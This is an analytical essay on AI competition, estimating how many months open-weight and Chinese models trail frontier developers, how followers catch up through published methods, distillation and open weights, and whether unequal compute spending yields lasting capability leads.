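A newcomer might be able to pay the listed price for chips and still not get them. Smaller teams found this in early 2026, when the large developers had already booked much of the capacity. A lower price per operation doesn't help a team that has to wait behind OpenAI. On this view, the hardware-cost argument holds even if computing becomes cheap, because the leaders would still get chips first.

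Yet two of the three leading developers own almost no chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Since xAI was willing to rent to a direct rival, a newcomer with that much money could presumably rent a data centre of that size too.

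Some newcomers have raised money on that scale. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years, mostly with outside capital, and xAI went from its founding in 2023 to more than 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But these are the companies that succeeded, and investors have put far more money into some places than others. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI figures reported by The Next Web (2026). California alone received $218 billion. These figures exclude public money, so the real gap between the two countries may be smaller.

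Chinese developers provide the best evidence that a team can get close to the frontier without the largest budget. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP to train. That is a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5, which scored nearly the same. The formula gives costs of about $22 million and $150 million for the two final training runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8×10^24 FLOP and scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which had used about 86 times as much compute six months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a count of models above that threshold leaves out one of the world's better models.

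The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and Grok 4's training seems to have been inefficient, since GPT-5 did better with far less computing. The Chinese models also came later, when algorithms were better and American developers had already shown what was possible. So the figures show that a skilled team short of chips can reach a level that others have already reached, but not that it could have got there first.

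The shortage may also get worse for newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and their share has been growing. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20 per cent and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five, leaving about 20 per cent for everyone else. To keep quadrupling after that, the two would need the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

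## How far behind the followers are, and how they catch up

Calculating a lag from budgets takes a lot of guesswork. Researchers can also measure it directly by finding out when the leading models first matched a follower's current model. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. According to Epoch AI, the two comparisons give similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

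### Turning test scores into months

Old tests become too easy for new models, and old models get almost nothing right on new tests, so no single test covers several years of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score on which GPT-5 got 150, gets around this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has a capability C. Each test has a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope k, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

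expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A computer finds the values of C, D and k that best fit all the known results. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect the tests.

Epoch AI used the scores to estimate that, from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed model. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

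Epoch AI used a generous rule for a match. It resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11, and Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

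In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so the newer figure is no evidence that open models are falling further behind. The lag also varied a lot over time. It disappeared for a while in mid-2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of the best closed model.

A different index gives a similar estimate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The lag had peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024.

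All these figures measure the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the leader will be alone at a new level before the follower reaches it. The two lags are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but they differ when the leader has just made a large jump.

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scaling01 gave a preliminary score of 155.5. That put it about five months behind, counting back to when a leading model first reached that score. But Anthropic had already given selected partners access to a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview would have scored 161, and on past trends Moonshot and Z.ai would reach that score in the last days of December 2026. Counting forward from April, the lag would be almost nine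 months, with a range of roughly 6.6 to 12.5 months for Z.ai.

### How close together the developers arrived

Epoch AI's published scores also show when each developer reached a given level. The table covers the seven developers that had matched GPT-5 by June 2026. It gives the release date of each developer's first model to score 150 or 155, with scores rounded to the nearest whole number, and how long after the first developer each one reached that level. Moonshot's last date relies on the preliminary score for Kimi K3.

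| Developer | Reached 150 | Lag | Reached 155 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | None | 5 February 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 3.4 months | 19 February 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | 3.6 months | 5 February 2026 | None |
| Z.ai | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 months | Not by late May 2026 | |
| Meta | 8 April 2026 | 8.0 months | 8 April 2026 | 2.0 months |
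| Alibaba | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 months | Not by late May 2026 | |
| Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 months | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 months |

OpenAI reached a score of 150 more than three months before any other developer. OpenAI and Anthropic then reached 155 on the same day, and Google followed two weeks later. The exact order is uncertain, since the uncertainty range for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex runs from 153 to 164. But the three developers clearly reached about the same level at about the same time, and the Chinese developers reached it months later.

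Longer records of the gap between the two countries are consistent with this. According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese model has been 4 to 14 months behind the best American one since 2023, averaging 7 months. The longest lag was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model matched until May 2024.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today reports that CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Epoch AI also gives the two models nearly equal scores. Much of the difference between "four months" and "eight months" therefore comes from how closely two models' scores must match to count as equal, rather than from disagreement about the models.

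Some reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put Chinese models 6 per cent behind in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent by October. These percentages don't translate directly into time. On Epoch AI's scale, a score of 155 is 3 per cent below 160, but the frontier takes over four months to rise those five points.

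Estimates in months haven't shrunk in the same way. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found that the gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric used.

### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

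Followers can be much further behind in one ability than an average score suggests. Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's calculation, and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. But ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that, in a joint British and American evaluation, it scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. They ran code of their choice on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

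In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Kimi K3 arrived ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. ExploitBench results suggest that Amodei's estimate was still reasonable for those cyber abilities.

Other cyber tests show a smaller gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks on computer networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, and on the simulated attacks it matched one that was nearly seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*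 put the cyber lag at six to seven months, using a newer model, GLM-5.3. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of following IKEA furniture assembly in photographs.

Developers can also train their models for particular tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern, since some of DeepSeek V4's largest deficits were on CAISI's private tests. A commenter in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* was more suspicious, noting that American models did best on tests that only the American government can run. Outsiders can't settle this without access to the tests. But American and Chinese developers don't seem to differ in how much they exaggerate scores overall. SPAR found that developers'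 own figures were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries.

Comparisons of public models may also miss the best ones, because developers use them internally first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, only in June. During those three and a half months, anyone comparing public models would have underestimated Anthropic's lead. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Such delays distort the measured lag only if leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. scaling01 thinks they do, because American developers test more thoroughly for safety, and guesses that this adds about a month.

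Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. The UK institute didn't optimise its set-up for open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. In October 2025, Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score several new open-weight models.

Cloutier and colleagues think followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. It took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which introduced models that reason at length before answering, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which made AI agents reliable. They conclude that the time halves with each era, but this trend rests on three points, and the last depends on the choice of starting model. Measured from GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own tests, the last gap was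 six months. The leading models had also improved by the time the open-weight models caught up.

### How followers catch up

Followers are closer to the leaders than their spending would suggest. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. According to the lag formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about ten months behind, even if both budgets grow quickly, but the measured lags are mostly between four and eight months. Either these developers use their chips unusually well or they get help from the leaders' work.

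**Published methods.** A follower can read how a leader did something instead of having to discover it. Even partial information helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. But large developers read the same papers, including DeepSeek's papers on saving computing, and if everyone adopts a method, a tenfold difference in computing remains tenfold. Ho also found that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their research costs.

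Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as when people left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral. But they also move to the richest developers, which pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. So it is unclear whether followers gain more from these moves than they lose.

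**Downloadable weights.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips to run it can use its abilities at once, without training. Within a year of the frontier reaching a given level, models that match that level can run on consumer graphics cards, according to Epoch AI. Running an open-weight model can also be much cheaper. In the UK institute's cyber tests, a task that cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The developer can't withdraw the weights later, and users can remove the model's safeguards. But downloading brings a team only up to the level of the best open-weight model, which is months behind the frontier.

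A developer can train its own model on a rival model's answers to a large number of questions, which researchers usually call distillation. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the outputs of its own R1, both of which it was free to use. A version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 94 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 97 per cent for R1. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 62 per cent against 72. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 per cent on MATH but only 34 per cent on GPQA. Distillation evidently transfers some abilities much better than others, and works less well for small models.

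Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower match a broad range of abilities with several times less computing, but not ten times less. The follower still has to do a lot of its own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning.

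Nobody outside Moonshot knows what data it used to train Kimi K3, and people disagree about how much distillation contributed. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation played at most a small part, and that Moonshot mainly scaled up known methods. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness in cyberattacks. That would make sense if American models refuse most requests for help with attacks, because a rival could then collect few useful answers to train on.

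**Theft.** Someone who steals a model's parameters gets its abilities without having to train it. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Neither case enabled a rival to catch up with the leading developers. Measurements of the lag might miss a successful theft, because the thief would have good reason not to release the model.

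**Independent discovery.** Several developers may find the same idea because they are working on the same problem with similar tools. After OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, other developers produced reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, although the figure for o1 is a guess. OpenAI hadn't published its method, but according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major developer was publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models compute for longer on each answer. But the later developers were not completely independent. Ho compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one team shows that something is possible, others put much more effort into it.

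### Arriving independently and copying

The counterargument to the hardware-cost argument holds only if several teams would have crossed the threshold independently at about the same time. A team that copies, however quickly, can cross only after the leader has, and only if the leader releases a model, publishes a method or fails to protect its secrets. If the leader used its new model only internally, independent rivals would still cross on schedule, but a team relying on distillation would have nothing to copy.

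Test scores don't show whether a developer copied a rival's model or reached the same capability independently. Timing gives some indication, because a large training run takes around three months. Google released its model within two weeks of the OpenAI and Anthropic releases on 5 February 2026, which was too soon to have trained a copy. The three companies therefore seem to have taken at least the last step independently, although all of them had learned from each other's earlier models. A lag of five to eight months leaves plenty of time for copying but doesn't prove it happened, since a smaller budget could cause the same delay.

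Cheaper hardware lets more teams afford their own training runs, and lets more teams run downloaded models or train on a rival's outputs. Only teams that don't need the leader's help add to the number of possible first movers. Evidence from early 2026 suggests there were about three such teams, perhaps four with Meta, which is far fewer than the number of developers that reach the same score within a year.

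### What would make the lags longer

Greater secrecy would mostly slow down the copiers. A leader that hid a breakthrough completely would also keep its rivals from knowing it was possible. Restricting access has a similar effect. While only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, other developers had little chance to collect its outputs for distillation. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

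Export controls also affect independent developers, and are one reason Ho thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening. Chinese developers can reduce the effect of the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing abroad, and in the longer run China may produce better chips of its own.

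The lag of open-weight models also depends on what developers choose to publish. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it reached 155 in April 2026. If Meta had published them, the best open-weight model would have been only two months behind at that level. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached it more than three months after Muse Spark.

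## Whether unequal spending gives a lasting lead in ability

A lag in months shows when a follower reaches a given level, but not how much better the leader's model is at a given time. That difference in ability could shrink even as the leader spends more, if each extra dollar buys less ability than the last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that it will shrink for this reason. Their "meek" models are those trained or run on a small budget.

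### A thousand dollars against a growing budget

The argument starts from loss, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss is better. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula that other researchers fitted to earlier training runs:

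L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. No model can get its loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. A model with that loss would typically give the correct token a probability of about 18 per cent. Loss above 1.7 is avoidable, but halving that excess takes about 90 times as much effective compute.

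Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP, which was roughly the frontier in 2017. The small developer's budget stays at $1,000, while the leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. Both get chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, the same rates as in the first lag table. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Both start with an avoidable loss of 0.85, so after t years the gap between them is:

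gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Years | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap | Leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 3.3 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 | $67,000 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 | $580,000 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | $340 million |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 | $110 trillion |

The leader pulls ahead at first, but it soon has little avoidable loss left to remove, and the small developer catches up. The gap is widest after:

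peak time = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 3.3 years

The starting budget doesn't appear in this formula. If both developers started with $1 million, the gap would still peak after 3.3 years, but at 0.07 instead of 0.20. The exponent matters much more. Using an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

After ten years the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much as the small developer for a loss only 0.09 lower. To show how small such differences are, the paper calculates how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. Its formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. Jayson Lynch, one of the three authors, told MIT Sloan that "you can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

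The lead in time, however, keeps growing, as the lag formula implies. Between years 10 and 20, the small developer's lag doubles from 4.8 years to 9.6, while the gap in loss shrinks by a factor of seven.

Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in ability. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of arithmetic, which a model needs for only a few of the tokens it predicts. If one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.002.

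The calculation also assumes that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on transformers and LSTMs suggest that gains for very small training runs were only about 1.3-fold a year. If the small developer improved at that rate while the leader kept the full 2.8-fold, the gap would peak at 0.43 after 4.7 years and still be 0.32 after ten. It would take several decades to close.

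### What happened to real models

Gundlach and colleagues checked their argument against scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They compared the best model overall with the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap between their scores had narrowed markedly.

Their theory predicts that users with a fixed budget will catch up faster than developers with a fixed budget. They estimate that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, so each year the same money runs a model effectively nine times larger. A model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, because its developer would also train it on ten times as much data. Users keep catching up until they can afford to run the best model available.

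The convergence in price shows that buyers can get good models cheaply, but it is little evidence of who can train them. A rich developer may have made the cheap model too, perhaps by training it on the outputs of its own larger model.

The evidence on training was inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues had no figures for training compute, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute, which limited them to open models. The gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed to be steady or growing. That could still fit the theory, since models with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023 and the theory predicts that their gap will peak around 2027, but the data can't yet show whether the gap will shrink after that.

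*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* has better data on training, covering 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Over the same period, the training compute of the highest-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the best model's performance at the start and 88 per cent at the end, so having the best model came to depend even more on spending.

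### The same two developers on three scales

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which the *Meek Models* team wrote with Alex Fogelson and Zachary Brown, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. For example, suppose the same two developers have models that do a job in steps and at first get 10 per cent of the steps wrong, and that this error rate falls in proportion to avoidable loss.

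One possible scale is the percentage of steps that a model gets right. Another is the number of nines of reliability, where 90 per cent is one nine, 99 per cent is two and 99.9 per cent is three. A third is the length of task that a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for this. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is:

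H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

The table uses s = 50 per cent and gives the small developer's figure first in each cell.

| Years | Steps correct | Nines | Task length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% and 90% | 1.0 and 1.0 | 7 and 7 |
| 5 | 96.5% and 98.7% | 1.5 and 1.9 | 20 and 53 |
| 10 | 98.8% and 99.8% | 1.9 and 2.8 | 57 and 414 |
| 20 | 99.86% and 99.997% | 2.8 and 4.6 | 478 and 24,800 |

The three columns compare the same models using different measures. Between year five and year twenty, the leader's advantage falls from 2.2 percentage points to 0.14, but it quadruples when measured in nines. Over the same period, the leader's tasks go from 2.7 to 52 times as long as the small developer's.

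The best scale for measuring ability depends on the job. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes two hypothetical software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. Once a cheaper agent and a more expensive one are both nearly always right, the expensive one is hardly worth paying for. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest possible project and will keep noticing the difference between the two agents.

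Sinha and colleagues tested how small differences in accuracy affect longer tasks. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. Among models that reason before answering, GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in one go, while the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432.

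But the formula is only a rough guide. Models that didn't reason first made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, so their error rate rose during the task. Models can also correct their mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

The research group METR measures the length of a task by the hours it takes human experts. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* assumes that the frontier and a developer with a fixed budget both start at the level of GPT-4. It also assumes that the frontier horizon doubles every seven months and that the developer passes through the same levels at 55 per cent of the speed.

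By that calculation, the leader's model succeeds on 96 per cent of one-hour tasks after five years and the small developer's on 69 per cent. After ten years the figures are almost 100 and 97 per cent, but the leader's horizon is about seven years of full-time work and the small developer's is 68 hours. These figures illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody can yet check the longer horizons. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

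Errors in the human timings may matter less for comparing developers than for judging one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the error changed both developers' horizons by the same factor, the ratio between them would stay the same. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

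### Which measures converge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* turns the example into a general rule. Let P(C) be a measure of ability that is smooth and never falls as effective compute C rises. One developer's compute grows by a factor of a each year and another's by a larger factor, b, both greater than 1. The measure converges if, for every such pair and every starting amount C₀:

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

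The paper calls measures that converge "meek" and all others "mighty".

When a measure has an upper bound, both developers' scores keep rising towards that same limit, so the difference between them must shrink towards zero. This applies to percentages, and also to loss if it is reversed so that higher is better.

A measure without an upper bound converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

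P(C) ÷ log log C → 0 as C grows

The theorem holds only if the rate at which P rises with log log C eventually either never decreases or never increases. Without this condition, a measure could rise in sudden steps of a full point that became ever rarer. It would grow more slowly than log log C on average, but the leader would be a full point ahead whenever it had taken a step that the small developer hadn't.

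The boundary is at log log C because taking the logarithm once gives the two developers different multiples of t, and taking it again turns the ratio of those multiples into a fixed difference. Here that difference approaches ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92), or about 0.66, so it persists without growing indefinitely.

Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when compute goes from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP. The number of nines grows in proportion to log C, and task length grows as a power of C, so teams with unequal spending don't converge on either measure. In practice, whether they converge usually depends on whether the measure has a ceiling.

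### Thresholds and contests

In this model, every developer eventually crosses any fixed threshold, but the higher the threshold, the longer the leader is the only one past it. The small developer takes 9.7 years to reach the level the leader reaches in five, and 19.3 years to reach the level the leader reaches in ten.

Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window". Trusted organisations could use it to study a powerful model and design safety procedures before such models become widespread, but it also lets a small group accumulate power. Export controls create a similar delay when the concern is a fixed ability, such as helping someone reproduce a known software flaw. The restricted country still reaches that ability later, as long as its chips and algorithms keep improving.

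In a contest, the ability needed to win rises as opponents improve. A chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the human world champion, but a small budget isn't enough to beat the strongest chess program, whose developers keep improving it.

A standard way to describe such contests gives each player a strength. A player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. Suppose a person has a strength of 1, a small developer's program 1,000 and the leader's program a million. Both programs beat the person at least 99.9 per cent of the time, so they look almost equal when measured against the person. But the leader's program also beats the small developer's 99.9 per cent of the time.

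Experiments with board games suggest how spending affects strength. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games, as one would expect if strength were proportional to compute. If the same rule held for the two developers, the leader would win 78 per cent of games after one year, 93 per cent after two and 99.8 per cent after five.

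Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, where strength rose as a power of training compute (*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, 2022).

Hex also has a ceiling, because nobody can do better than perfect play. Jones's program reached it on a nine-by-nine board in under three hours on a single graphics card, and more compute couldn't improve its play after that. Each increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the richer player's advantage lasts longer in a more complex game. Attacking and defending computer networks may have no practical ceiling, since each side keeps adapting to the other.

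The theorems don't cover contests in which a slight lead wins the whole reward, as when a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest. A developer's reward then depends on other developers' scores as well as its own.

Even if teams reach the threshold of automating all of an AI researcher's work at about the same time, that doesn't guarantee they will remain equally capable, because they will then compete on what they do with their AI researchers.

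### Models trained by trial and error

The original argument was about models that learn to predict human text, and that text limits what there is to learn. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that no human has written down. Later studies have found ceilings in some cases but not others.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how language models improve at mathematics problems. For a fixed model and set of problems, the share R of problems solved followed this curve:

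R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the model improves. The curve predicted the results of a 100,000-chip-hour run from the first half of that run.

The ceiling depended on the training method and the size of the model. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. This is a problem for the convergence argument, which assumes that both developers are approaching the same limit. A developer that doesn't know about the better arithmetic could spend any amount on the same training and still stop at 0.52. To get higher, it would have to discover the improvement, learn it from somebody else or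 train a larger model.

The ceiling also depends on the training problems. *RLVE (2025)* started with a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 chip-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 chip-hours on the same problems raised its average score by 0.49 percentage points. Training it instead for about 1,100 chip-hours in environments that adapt to the model raised the score by 3.37 points. The original problems were partly what had limited the model, so developers that can afford to build better ones may keep improving their models after others have stopped.

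In games, researchers can measure ability on a scale with no maximum. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They had the programs play the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a lead of that size wins about four games in five.

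If this continued, higher spending alone would add 120 to 130 points a year to the leader's advantage over the small developer. But the largest run used only 10^19 FLOP, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment follows such a regular law. It is too early to say which pattern will hold for the skills that matter most in AI research.

### When the leader's budget stops growing

The small developer's leading rival can't realistically increase its spending 3.57-fold a year for twenty years. A single training run would then cost about $110 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. Money, electricity or chips would run short well before that.

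Customers might also stop paying for improvements. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) compares language models to airliners, which got faster for decades until the Boeing 747. Supersonic planes could cross the Atlantic in half the time, but they cost too much to build and fly, and most airliners today still resemble the 747. Raffel suspects that models much smaller than those at the frontier will be good enough for many uses. That seems plausible for recipes and simple programming, but less so for contests, where "good enough" depends on what the opponent has.

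Slower growth in compute doesn't necessarily change which measures converge. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* proves that the same measures converge, though it takes longer, if the developers' compute grows as different powers of time, such as t² and t³, instead of exponentially.

Suppose instead that the leader's budget stops growing after five years, when the leader is spending 580 times as much as the small developer. The gap in loss after ten years is then 0.06 rather than 0.09, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that a slowdown has little effect on this gap. The lag changes much more, staying at 4.7 years instead of continuing to grow. The leader's tasks stay 2.7 times as long as the small developer's.

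Most real competitors' budgets grow, so they are closer to a follower whose budget stays a constant fraction of the leader's than to the developer with a fixed $1,000. Anson Ho of Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the computing gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same, which would explain why the gap in ability has too. In the model, a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's budget has 43 per cent more avoidable loss at any given time. Its percentage of correct answers converges on the leader's, but it remains about 0.16 nines less reliable, and the tasks it can complete stay about 30 per cent shorter.

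## What a lead of months is worth when AI does AI research

Several teams may, within months of one another, build AI that can do the work of an AI researcher, and each will then be able to use it for further research. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether the first team could turn such a short lead into a decisive strategic advantage. He found that in past races between states to build nuclear weapons, satellites and long-range missiles, the runner-up typically finished a few months to a few years behind. For example, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

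With gaps like these, the number of projects that go through takeoff at the same time depends on how long takeoff lasts. Bostrom also pointed out that if progress accelerates, the gap in ability can widen while the gap in time stays the same. A project that starts close behind the leader can therefore be far less capable when the leader finishes.

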